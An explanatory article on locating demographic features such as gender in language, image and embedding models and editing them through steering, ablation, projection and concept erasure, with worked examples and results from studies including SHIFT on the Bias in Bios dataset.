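# Steering AI models along gender, race and other demographic features found without labels

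## Demographic features in a model and how they are edited

Language models and image models compute with long lists of numbers, and some directions in the space of those numbers, called demographic features, track gender, race, age or another protected attribute. Several methods can find these features without labels such as "woman" or "Black", and researchers can then weaken or strengthen a feature while the model runs. Researchers call this steering, which means changing a model's internal activity along a chosen direction without retraining the model. The usual aim is to reduce bias. For example, if a model that screens job applications carries no trace of a candidate's race past a certain layer, the later layers can't use race to discriminate. Other researchers strengthen a feature to find out what it does or to push a model's output towards one group.

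Researchers first edited demographic features in word embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that older language software assigned to words. They have since tried it in models that classify professions, process clinical notes, make hiring decisions and generate images. The method is similar in each case. Researchers find some directions, pick the one that represents the attribute, edit it and measure the effect. Many of the difficulties are in picking the direction and editing it.

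### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates them with information from the surrounding text. An activation is the list that the model computes at one layer for one token. Image models compute activations for small patches of a picture. An activation often has more than a thousand entries, and one can treat it as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions.

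A feature is a direction in that space that stands for some property of the input or output. If u is a vector of length one in the feature's direction, the dot product h·u measures how much of the feature an activation h contains. This number, called the activation's reading along u, is found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. If u stands for femininity, a high reading at the word "nurse" means that the activation there has a large component in the femininity direction, whether or not anyone in the text is a woman.

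Treating features as straight directions is an approximation. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, distinguishes a weak hypothesis, that networks encode some features as roughly straight directions, from a strong one, that they encode nearly all features this way. Braun judges the strong version almost certainly false for the transformer networks behind current language models. The weak version has plenty of support. For example, a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, can often detect gender or sentiment from a single direction.

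Single neurons, the individual entries in a list, are worse targets for editing. A network seems to represent far more features than it has neurons by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Researchers call this superposition, and it means that one neuron takes part in many unrelated features. In *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026), switching off individual neurons in the small models GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 did not significantly reduce stereotyped text. The paper attributes this to superposition and proposes trying sparse autoencoders next.

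### Finding directions without labels

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder computes how strongly each feature i is present in the activation h:

fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ·h + aᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights, aᵢ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero, so a feature is either off or on to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength:

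ĥ = b + f₁(h)d₁ + f₂(h)d₂ + …

People who talk about adding or removing "the gender feature" mean the arrow dᵢ. Papers often call unit i a latent.

To train the SAE, researchers collect activations while the model reads a large body of ordinary text, then adjust the weights step by step to lower a loss. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained SAEs on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, averaged this quantity over all activations:

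‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h)‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared distance between the original activation and its copy. The second is a penalty on every active feature, and λ sets its size. Without the penalty, the SAE could make a good copy by mixing thousands of features, none of which would need to mean anything. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the copy, by shrinking all its strengths and stretching all its directions to compensate. Some newer designs have no penalty and keep only the k strongest features for each activation.

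The loss has no term for gender or any other concept. If training produces a feature for mentions of women, it is because the feature helped reconstruct the activations with a lower loss.

A dictionary may not have a feature for a given group. The largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token, but it had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, even though Claude could list them all. Whether a concept had its own feature depended closely on how often it came up in the training text. A dictionary could therefore have a clean feature for a large religion and none for a small one, which would leave a researcher without a feature to use in studying or reducing bias against the small one.

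Principal component analysis (PCA) is much older and needs no neural network. It starts by subtracting the average activation from every activation in a collection. The first principal component is the unit direction v along which the activations vary most, which is the v that maximises vᵀCv, where C is the covariance matrix of the collection. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. These components are the eigenvectors of C, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its component.

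PCA can return at most as many directions as the space has dimensions, whereas an SAE can learn many times more. PCA's directions must also be perpendicular to each other, but the directions for gender and occupation inside a model need not be. PCA ranks directions only by variance, so in a general collection of text the top component might well track topic or formality. Gender ranks first when it accounts for most of the variation in the data, so researchers often run PCA on a small collection built to vary in gender and little else. Choosing the data this way partly substitutes for labeling it.

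### Picking out the gender feature

Training produces a dictionary of thousands or millions of unlabelled features. Someone then has to decide which one represents gender, and this step requires human judgement even when the features were discovered fully automatically.

The simplest way to interpret a feature is to collect the passages on which it is strongest and have a person or a second language model describe what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues mostly searched with prompts. They ran a sentence about the concept, looked at which features were active, and filtered out those that were also active on "negative" prompts about something else. A description made from such passages is based only on the text that activates the feature. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, point out that it is therefore independent of any influence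 the feature has on what the model writes. Later tests on bias-related features in Claude 3 Sonnet found that the text that activates a feature was a poor guide to its effects.

A more systematic way uses labelled data. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, computed the correlation between each feature's strength and a yes-or-no label for a demographic category, and kept the 100 features per layer with the largest correlations, positive or negative. But the choice of statistic matters a lot. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, worked on CLIP, a network that places images and captions in one shared space, and ranked the features of a single SAE by three different measures of maleness and femaleness:

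- the weight each feature received in a probe for gender;
- its correlation with how well CLIP matched the photo to captions such as "a photo of a male";
- the distance between its range of values on photos of men and its range on photos of women.

They then removed the top features from each ranking in the same way and measured the gender skew of image search results, where zero means the same gender mix as the whole collection. On celebrity photos, the skew fell from 0.114 before any edit to 0.056 with the probe's ranking and 0.035 with the distance ranking. The caption ranking failed to find the relevant features. The three rankings produced different "gender features" even though they used the same dictionary and gender labels.

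One can also select features by what they do. Shan and Mueller define a feature's indirect effect on an answer y as

IE = log p(y | feature as it is) − log p(y | feature set to zero)

A feature has a large effect on an answer if switching it off makes the answer much less likely. Measuring this takes a separate run of the model for each feature, so researchers usually estimate it from gradients, a method called attribution. The method seems decent. On two test prompts, Templeton and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.81 between attribution and the measured effect of switching a feature off, compared with only 0.12 between a feature's strength and that effect.

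*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) looks for features that play a part in stereotyping a group, since a feature can respond to the group without doing so. The researchers hold a story fixed and vary only the answer. In one item, a grandfather and a grandson are trying to book a cab on a phone, and the question is who was uncomfortable with the phone. They keep the features that differ most between the stereotyped answer, "grandfather", and the alternative, "grandson". This narrows the search by excluding features that respond to both answers alike, but a feature that just fires on words for old people might still get through.

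When an attribute is known in advance, researchers can quickly find a direction for it from labelled examples by averaging the activations for each of two groups and subtracting one average from the other. Templeton and colleagues built such difference-in-means directions from a handful of examples for seven concepts that their SAE features could steer. The directions for gender bias and one other concept steered about as well as the SAE features, but the other five did not work. Templeton and colleagues think a dictionary of SAE features is valuable mainly because it reveals things nobody had thought to look for. That is a weaker reason to use unsupervised discovery for gender and race, which researchers already know to look for.

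### Features for groups and features for talk about bias

Names like "gender feature" can refer to two different kinds of feature. A group feature responds to signs of membership in a demographic group, such as feminine pronouns, mentions of Black patients or photos of men. A bias-topic feature responds to talk about bias, fairness or discrimination. The two are easy to confuse in a list of descriptions, and several "debiasing" studies edit bias-topic features.

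One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is active on passages about gender gaps in the professions, such as a remark that female nurses far outnumber male ones. Templeton and colleagues named it "gender bias awareness". When they turned it up and asked Claude to finish a sentence that began with a question to a nurse, Claude favoured female pronouns and then discussed how nursing has historically been a women's profession. Someone who chose this feature by its name to make the model fairer would have strengthened the stereotype, although the model would also have commented on it.

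In *debiaSAE*, Sasse, Chen and colleagues (2024) searched for features whose descriptions mentioned fairness, gender equity or related ideas, and picked 12 by hand. They used these to steer PaliGemma 2, a Google model that answers questions about images, on a task of choosing the caption with the right pronoun for photos of people at work. Their most useful feature was described as "terms related to gender dynamics and equity". With one version of the model, on photos of a single person, pushing this feature down with a coefficient of −40 worked best, raising accuracy from 58% to 69%. When the prompt contained a misleading hint about the person's gender, pushing it up with a coefficient of +40 worked best, raising accuracy from 52% to 68%. In that second test, the gap between the sexes also changed sign, from −0.85 (much more accurate for men) to +0.36 (more accurate for women).

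This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the feature represents fairness and that a model needs more of it. The direction clearly affects which pronoun the model picks, but whether one should push along it or against it depends on the test. Sasse and colleagues also chose the best method, feature and coefficient separately for each set of images and reported the score on those same images, so the gains are probably somewhat too high.

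### The edits

The plainest edit is to add a multiple of a direction d to every activation:

h′ = h + αd

A positive α pushes the activation towards the concept and a negative α pushes it away. The push is the same size however much of the feature the activation already had.

Zero-ablation sets an SAE feature's value to zero, which amounts to subtracting exactly what the SAE attributed to it:

h′ = h − fᵢ(h)dᵢ

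Where the feature was off, nothing changes. Clamping generalises this by forcing the feature to a fixed value c, and zero-ablation is the case c = 0:

h′ = h + (c − fᵢ(h))dᵢ

Templeton and colleagues expressed c as a multiple of the largest value they had seen the feature take, and typically tried multiples between −10 and 10. At extremes such as 100, the model tended to break down, for instance by repeating one token endlessly.

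Projection needs no dictionary, only a direction u of length one. It removes everything in the activation that lies along u, whichever feature put it there:

h′ = h − (h·u)u

An affine edit moves the reading to a fixed neutral value m instead of to zero:

h′ = h − (h·u − m)u

With m = 0 this is projection again. A common choice for m is the midpoint between the average readings of two groups, say texts about men and texts about women. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, use this version for hiring decisions, with directions from labelled group averages, because in early trials projection left some models, Google's Gemma 3 among them, unable to give a valid answer. A likely reason is that neither group's activations sit anywhere near zero along the direction, so a reading of zero is something the later layers have never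 had to handle. (Karvonen and Marks call projection "zero-ablation". The names in this literature are not stable, and it pays to check the formula.)

An SAE never copies an activation perfectly, which further complicates editing. The true activation is h = ĥ + r, where ĥ is the SAE's copy and r is whatever it failed to reconstruct. For the dictionaries in Claude 3 Sonnet, r held up to about a third of the variance. Templeton and colleagues edit ĥ and then add r back unchanged, as the formulas for zero-ablation and clamping above assume. *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) removes a preference for fancy formatting from models that grade answers. It replaces the whole activation with the edited copy, which discards r, and it edits only the first ten layers because the copies got drastically worse after that.

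Keeping r preserves any information about gender it contains. Removing it discards everything the SAE missed, most of which has nothing to do with gender, so some of the change in the model's output will come from the inaccurate copy rather than the edit. Running the model on the unedited copy would show how much.

Bărbălau and colleagues made the only direct comparison of masking (zero-ablation that discards r) and projection, again on celebrity photos. They measured the gender skew of search results and how well hair colour could still be classified from CLIP's embeddings for the worst-served group, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

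| Edit | Gender skew (lower is better) | Worst-group score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.114 | 0.755 |
| Masking the gender features | 0.061 | 0.528 |
| Projection, axis from decoder directions | 0.067 | 0.652 |
| Projection, axis from encoder weights | 0.035 | 0.629 |
| Encoder projection, softened | 0.079 | 0.752 |

Masking made the hair-colour classifier nearly useless. Projection did less damage, but it reduced the skew more than masking did only when Bărbălau and colleagues built the gender axis from the encoder's weights, so projection is not better in itself. The softened version, which blends the encoder weights before projecting, kept almost all of the accuracy but lost more than half of the reduction in skew.

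### A worked example

Two dimensions are enough to show why these edits behave differently. Let the group direction be g = (1, 0) and the occupation direction be o = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length one, and their dot product is 0.6, so they lean towards each other. Take an activation with two units of the group feature and one unit of the occupation feature:

h = 2g + 1o = (2.6, 0.8)

Its reading along o is 2.6 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2, of which 1 comes from occupation and 1.2 from the group feature. If the occupation is nursing and the group feature is gender, for example, a later layer that relies on this reading would treat the person as more than twice as nurse-like because of gender alone.

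For the affine edit, suppose a second group has the same occupation but none of the group feature, so its activation is (0.6, 0.8). The two groups' readings along g are 2.6 and 0.6, and their midpoint is 1.6.

| Edit | Result | Reading along g | Reading along o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 0.8) | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Zero-ablate g | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Project out g | (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.64 |
| Affine edit to the midpoint | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1.6 |
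| Add 3g | (5.6, 0.8) | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Zero-ablation here removes the two units of gender and leaves exactly one unit of occupation, as intended. But this depends on the SAE having found the correct directions and amounts for both. The reading along g is still 0.6, because the occupation direction has a component along g. In a population where most nurses are women, a probe could still guess gender from what is left.

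Projection reduces the reading along g to zero, but it also lowers the occupation reading from 1 to 0.64. The affine edit moves both groups to the same point, so later computation is the same for both, and it keeps their readings within the ordinary range. Both groups now have an occupation reading of 1.6, midway between 2.2 and 1.0.

Adding 3g has the clearest side effect, raising the occupation reading from 2.2 to 4.0, an increase of 3 × 0.6. This is an off-target effect, a change in something the edit was not meant to change. It is caused by entanglement, which Braun defines as two feature directions not being at right angles. If the dot product of g and o were zero instead of 0.6, adding any amount of g would leave the reading along o unchanged.

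In the same toy space, PCA can fail to find either the gender or the occupation direction. If the amounts of g and o vary independently and equally across a collection of activations, the first principal component is (0.89, 0.45), which lies exactly halfway between the two directions and accounts for 80% of the variance.

An SAE can in principle recover g and o separately, but it can also mix them. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that when the dictionary is too small to give every feature its own entry, the SAE mixes correlated features because doing so lowers the reconstruction error. In the paper's simplest test, the SAE had room for one feature, but the data contained two at right angles, and the second occurred only when the first did. The learned direction contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first. In tests on the language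 model Gemma 2 2B with dictionaries of 128 to 65,536 features, larger dictionaries mixed features less, but all of them did so to some degree. Gender and occupation are correlated in almost any body of text, so a "gender feature" may well also partly represent occupations such as nursing.

A real experiment should check what else changed in the model besides its bias score. The score can fall because the model has stopped using gender or because it has become worse at everything, and only a separate test of its other abilities can distinguish the two. Reducing one bias can also increase another, a risk that Bărbălau and colleagues acknowledge but did not test for.

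A demographic attribute can be entangled with several other features, so a single number like 0.6 rarely describes the entanglement. For example, a direction for race may partly capture dialect, income, geography or disease, and a model has good reason to use some of these.

Most bias tests rely on templates, which are fixed prompt patterns with slots for a name, a group or a job. Researchers often choose the feature, layer and strength of an edit using similar prompts, so the edit may not work on other kinds of prompts. When Ronge and colleagues tried to reproduce Anthropic's steering results on Llama 3.1, they found the basic effects, but these were sensitive to the layer, the steering strength and the context of the prompt.

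## The gender direction in word embeddings

The first widely known attempt to remove a demographic direction involved word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector. Software learns a word's vector from the words that tend to occur near it in a large body of text, so words with related meanings end up close together. Differences between vectors are also meaningful. Subtracting "woman" from "man" gives nearly the same vector as subtracting "queen" from "king", so a program can complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to what?"

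Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, found that the same arithmetic that pairs "king" for men with "queen" for women also pairs "computer programmer" with "homemaker". They studied a popular embedding with 300 numbers per word, which the word2vec algorithm had learned from Google News articles. They aimed to remove its stereotypes while keeping the difference between "queen" and "king".

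### Ten word pairs and one direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues began with ten pairs of words that differ mainly in gender, such as "she" and "he", "daughter" and "son", and "Mary" and "John". If gender were the only difference within each pair, the ten difference vectors would be parallel. They aren't, partly because words have other senses ("man" can also mean to staff a station) and partly because each pair has its own associations. The researchers used PCA to extract what the vectors have in common.

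PCA normally starts by subtracting the average, which here would have removed much of what the ten differences had in common. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead centred each pair on its own midpoint. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the two words of pair i, this amounts to finding the eigenvectors of

C = ¼ Σᵢ (xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ − yᵢ)ᵀ

The first component explained most of the variance. With ten random vectors, the variance explained falls much more gradually from one component to the next, so the small sample is unlikely to account for the result. Bolukbasi and colleagues called the first component g and treated it as the gender direction.

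The method was only partly unsupervised. People chose the ten pairs by hand to reflect gender, so the first component could hardly have represented anything else. The method also relied on human judgement about which words should keep their gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to list 218 gender-specific words, a choice they call subjective. They then trained a classifier to extend the list to 6,449 of the embedding's three million words and phrases, and treated the rest as neutral.

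### Neutralise and equalise

The neutralise step projects g out of every neutral word and rescales the result to length one.

The equalise step deals with pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", which should differ in gender and nothing else. Let ν be the midpoint of the pair with its g component removed. The two words become

ν + sg and ν − sg, with s = √(1 − ‖ν‖²)

where the value of s gives both vectors length one. A neutralised word such as "babysit" has no component along g, so its dot product with either grandparent is now the same. The cost is that any other difference within the pair disappears too. For example, people speak of grandfathering a regulation but never of grandmothering one, and the equalised vectors can't reflect this.

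To test the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated the 150 word pairs that best matched the difference between "she" and "he", and asked ten crowd workers whether each pair reflected a gender stereotype. The share of pairs that at least half of the workers judged stereotyped fell from 19% to 6%. The best match for "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Ordinary performance barely changed. Scores on two tests of whether related words have similar vectors went from 62.3 to 62.4 and from 54.5 to 54.1, and the score on a general analogy test stayed at 57.0.

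These are good results, but the analogy test measures bias along almost the same direction that the edit removed, so it would miss any stereotype that the embedding stores elsewhere.

### Finding biased groups without word pairs

Swinger, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2018), in *What are the biases in my word embedding?*, developed a method that doesn't need anyone to name a sensitive attribute. It does need a list of first names, which they took from US Social Security records. The method has four steps:

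1. Sort the names into 12 clusters by the similarity of their vectors.
2. Sort the 30,000 most frequent lower-case words into 64 clusters, which turn out to be topics such as food or occupations.
3. Within each topic, find the three words most strongly associated with each group of names.
4. Rotate the name vectors at random 10,000 times, and keep an association only if it is stronger than such random alignments would normally produce.

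The name clusters differed by gender, race and age, though the algorithm had no information about any of these. One consisted of evidently Israeli names, a group a US researcher might not have thought to test. The method found 235 significant associations in the word2vec embedding. Swinger and colleagues showed crowd workers the words from the 12 strongest topics and asked which group of names each set stereotypically goes with. Workers had about eight groups to choose from, on average across the three embeddings tested, and their most common answer agreed with the algorithm 72% of the time.

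The method can only find groups whose names are distinctive. For instance, Swinger and colleagues found an Asian-American cluster when they used surnames but not when they used first names.

They also ran it on Bolukbasi's debiased embedding. The most male clusters of names no longer had any significant associations, which suggests the debiasing partly worked. But the names still clustered by gender, with one group 99% female and another 5% female.

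### Stereotyped words stay together

*Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) argued that debiasing had mostly hidden the bias. Removing one direction out of 300 leaves most similarities between words nearly unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher".

They tested Bolukbasi's embedding and GN-GloVe, which Zhao and colleagues had trained from scratch to concentrate gender in one removable coordinate. In every test they excluded words that are gendered by definition or replaced them with names. They measured a word's "gender" by its position along the he–she direction before debiasing.

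In the clustering test, an algorithm split the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two clusters without labels. The classification test trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 strongly biased words and used it to predict the gender of 4,000 others. Guessing would score about 50% in either test. A third analysis compared the number of male-biased words among each profession's nearest neighbours with the profession's original bias.

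| Test | word2vec | After Bolukbasi's method | Ordinary GloVe | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters match gender | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Classifier predicts gender | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of neighbours with original bias | 0.747 | 0.606 | 0.820 | 0.792 |

A program that screens CVs could therefore learn to favour men from words stereotypically associated with them, even if its input has no component along the gender direction g.

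The first two tests use the most strongly biased words, so the figures would probably be lower for ordinary vocabulary. Some of the clustering is also legitimate, since sports terms would group together by topic even in an embedding with no trace of gender. The tests can't separate this kind of similarity from stereotype, and it isn't obvious that any test could.

### Removing everything a linear classifier can use

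One reply was that Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed too few directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection. This method trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors, projects out the direction the classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier on what remains until no linear classifier does better than guessing. Every round needs labels, so the method is not unsupervised. For word embeddings, the labels came from each word's position along the he–she direction.

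On GloVe vectors, 35 rounds reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49.3%. Removing ten learned directions reduced it to 54.4%, while removing the differences between ten hand-picked word pairs left it at 80.7%. After the 35 rounds, the stereotyped words no longer formed male and female clusters, but the correlation between a profession's original bias and that of its neighbours only fell from 0.852 to 0.734.

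Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) found in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* that a single projection, along the difference between the two groups' average vectors, removed gender information about as well as the 35 rounds and disturbed the other words less. Ravfogel and colleagues' conclusion that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions now looks like an overestimate, at least for what linear classifiers can use.

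Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why one direction is enough. Their theorem states that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if the groups have the same average vector. ("Better" here means a lower expected loss, for any convex loss function.)

A linear classifier can beat a constant guess only if the two groups have different average vectors. The classifier gives each vector x a score b + w·x. Because the loss is convex, a group's average loss is at least the loss at its average score, which depends only on the group's average vector. If the average vectors are equal, so are the average scores, and giving everyone that score would do at least as well. Conversely, if the average vectors differ, a classifier can beat the constant guess by setting w to a small multiple of the difference between them.

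Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that changes the vectors least, in mean squared distance. For two groups it reduces to

x′ = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

where δ is the difference between the group averages, μ is the overall average and Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors. Each vector moves only along δ, as in an affine edit, but Σ⁻¹ takes account of correlations between dimensions when setting how far.

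### What the guarantee leaves open

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. If half of one group's values along some direction are −1 and half are +1, while the other group's are all 0, both groups average zero, but a classifier that uses distance from zero separates them perfectly. Ravfogel and colleagues saw something like this after their 35 rounds. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance, but a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. One nonlinear classifier's failure to recover gender is therefore weak evidence that the information is gone.

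Several newer methods also try to block nonlinear classifiers. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, learn a projection that makes the groups' whole distributions match. Removing more dimensions strengthens the erasure but loses more of the other information. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, erase gradually and track how much useful information disappears. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, prove that their autoencoder would block every classifier under ideal conditions. One condition is that everything worth keeping is statistically independent of the attribute, but occupation is not independent of gender.

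Another limit is that the guarantee covers only a linear classifier that reads the edited vectors directly. Word embeddings are often only the input to a network, whose later layers may recover what was removed. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed linear information about parts of speech from single layers of a language model. When they edited any of the first seven layers, later layers recovered much of that information. Belrose and colleagues therefore edit every layer in order, computing each edit from activations that already include the earlier edits. They tested this on parts of speech too, so it remains unclear how well it works for gender.

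The hardest problem is that gender is correlated with things a model should know. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that when an attribute such as gender is associated with a task, no edit can equalise the attribute's group averages both overall and within each task category without also destroying the linear information about the task.

For example, suppose half the women in a dataset are nurses but only a tenth of the men, and a linear "nurse score" is 1 for nurses and 0 for everyone else. The women average 0.5 and the men 0.1. An edit that equalises these averages but keeps nurses one point above non-nurses of the same gender has to lower every woman's score by 0.4 relative to the men's. Female nurses then score lower than male nurses, so anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can tell their gender from the score.

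He and colleagues found this kind of leak in practice. They applied LEACE to embeddings of celebrity photos from four image models, using 85 pairs of attributes. In every model, the erased attribute could still be detected among photos that shared the other attribute in the pair. They also note that the guarantee holds exactly only on the data used to fit the edit.

The same problem may help explain a result from Belrose and colleagues. They used LEACE to remove gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an early transformer model. They then tested a classifier that predicts each person's profession from these representations. The average gap between women and men in how often it recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they retrained the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158,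 even though no linear classifier could detect gender across the whole dataset.

A variant of LEACE by He and colleagues instead equalises the averages within each profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had earlier tried something similar, training each round's classifier on people from a single profession. Equalising within professions leaves the association between gender and profession in place, so a linear classifier can still guess that a nurse is probably a woman.

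## Removing gender features from a profession classifier

LEACE and similar methods need gender labels, and the labels only help if gender and profession aren't perfectly correlated in the data. Suppose every man in a dataset is a professor and every woman is a nurse. The difference between the average vectors for men and women is then the same as the difference between those for professors and nurses. LEACE would erase profession along with gender, and no linear classifier trained on the result could predict profession better than guessing.

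Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) proposed a way around this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. Their method, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming), uses SAEs to break a model's activations into features, and a person then decides which features are irrelevant to the task. The person needs no gender labels, only a sense of what should count as evidence that someone is a nurse.

### A training set where gender gives the answer

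Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues released in 2019. According to *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025), the training portion has 257,478 biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each biography has a label for one of 28 occupations and a gender label, male or female, based on its pronouns.

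Marks and colleagues used only the nurses and professors, and made two sets. The "ambiguous" set contains only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicts profession perfectly. The "balanced" set has equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. The challenge is to train on the ambiguous set and get a profession classifier that also works on the balanced one.

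The classifier is a linear probe on Pythia-70M, an open language model with about 70 million parameters. Its input is the layer 4 activations, averaged over all the tokens in a biography. Before any edit, it mostly classified people by gender. On the balanced set, its answers matched people's genders 87.4% of the time and their professions 61.9% of the time.

We can use these two figures to calculate the classifier's accuracy for different groups. For male nurses and female professors, an answer matches exactly one of the profession and gender labels. For male professors and female nurses, it matches both or neither. The classifier was therefore right about 99.3% of the male professors and female nurses (61.9 + 87.4 − 50) but only 24.5% of the male nurses and female professors (50 + 61.9 − 87.4).

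### The four steps of SHIFT

SHIFT starts by finding the features that the classifier relies on. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia's embedding layer, which turns each token into its initial vector, and on the outputs of every later layer and of the main components inside it. They then scored each feature by its indirect effect, as Shan and Mueller do for text generation, but measured the effect on the classifier's loss,

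m = −log C(y|x)

where C(y|x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct profession y for biography x. A feature matters if setting it to zero raises this loss.

They estimated these effects from gradients, but a single gradient can be misleading. Suppose a feature lowers the loss by one unit as its strength goes from 0 to 1, and makes no further difference above 1. At a strength of 4 the gradient is zero, which suggests that the feature does nothing, although switching it off would raise the loss by one unit. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients, which average the gradient over ten strengths between zero and the actual value f:

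IE ≈ (0 − f) × average of ∂m/∂f at 0, 0.1f, 0.2f, …, 0.9f

In the example, three of the ten strengths (0, 0.4 and 0.8) are below 1, where the gradient is −1. The average gradient is therefore −0.3, and the estimate is −4 × −0.3 = 1.2, reasonably close to the true effect of 1. The correction matters most in the earliest layers, where the single-gradient method underestimated the effects.

Marks and colleagues added up each feature's effects over a biography's tokens, averaged the totals over biographies, and kept the 67 features whose average exceeded a threshold. These estimates can't separate gender features from profession features, because both lower the loss on the ambiguous set.

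In the second step, the researchers judged whether each feature was relevant to the task. They looked at the passages that activated the feature most strongly in The Pile, a large public collection of text, and at the tokens whose probabilities changed most when they switched it off. They judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, including one that made female-associated words more likely in biographies of women.

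Marks and colleagues point out that SHIFT can work even when nobody knows in advance what the unwanted signal is. This experiment doesn't really test that, because they built the training set to make gender the unwanted signal and knew to look for it. They also acknowledge that different people might label the same features differently.

The third step is to zero-ablate the irrelevant features, leaving the SAEs' reconstruction errors in place.

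The optional fourth step is to retrain the probe on the edited activations. Ablation may have removed some useful information or moved the activations into a range that the old probe handles badly, and a new probe can adjust. But the retraining uses the same ambiguous set, so if enough gender information survived, the new probe could learn to use it again. Retraining brought back much of the gap between women and men when Belrose and colleagues tried it after LEACE.

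### Results on Pythia and Gemma

In the final version of the paper, Marks and colleagues (2025) added Google's larger Gemma 2 2B, using existing SAEs. There they judged 43 of 46 features irrelevant. They also compared SHIFT with several alternatives:

- ablating the same number of random SAE features;
- concept bottleneck probing, which trains the probe only on how similar the model's representation of a biography is to each of a list of concepts;
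- ablating the same number of neurons or features as in SHIFT, but choosing those with the largest effects on gender accuracy in the balanced set;
- training the probe on the balanced set itself, as a target for the other methods.

The table gives accuracy on the balanced set, in percent. For gender, 50 is ideal because the answers then match people's gender no more often than chance. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups.

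| Method | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 81.9 | 18.2 |
| Random features | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 82.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 50.1 | 86.7 |
| Neurons chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 84.3 | 5.6 |
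| Features chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 51.5 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 52.4 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 50.6 | 93.1 |

SHIFT with retraining did about as well as training on balanced data, without using any biographies of male nurses or female professors. Ablating random features had no effect, so the choice of features matters. Features chosen by human judgement worked about as well as those chosen with labels, somewhat better for Pythia's worst group and somewhat worse on Gemma.

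Neurons were much worse targets for removal, as expected from superposition. The neurons most involved in detecting gender also helped detect profession, and removing them from Gemma left the worst group with 5.6% accuracy. Marks and colleagues wanted to run SHIFT itself on neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

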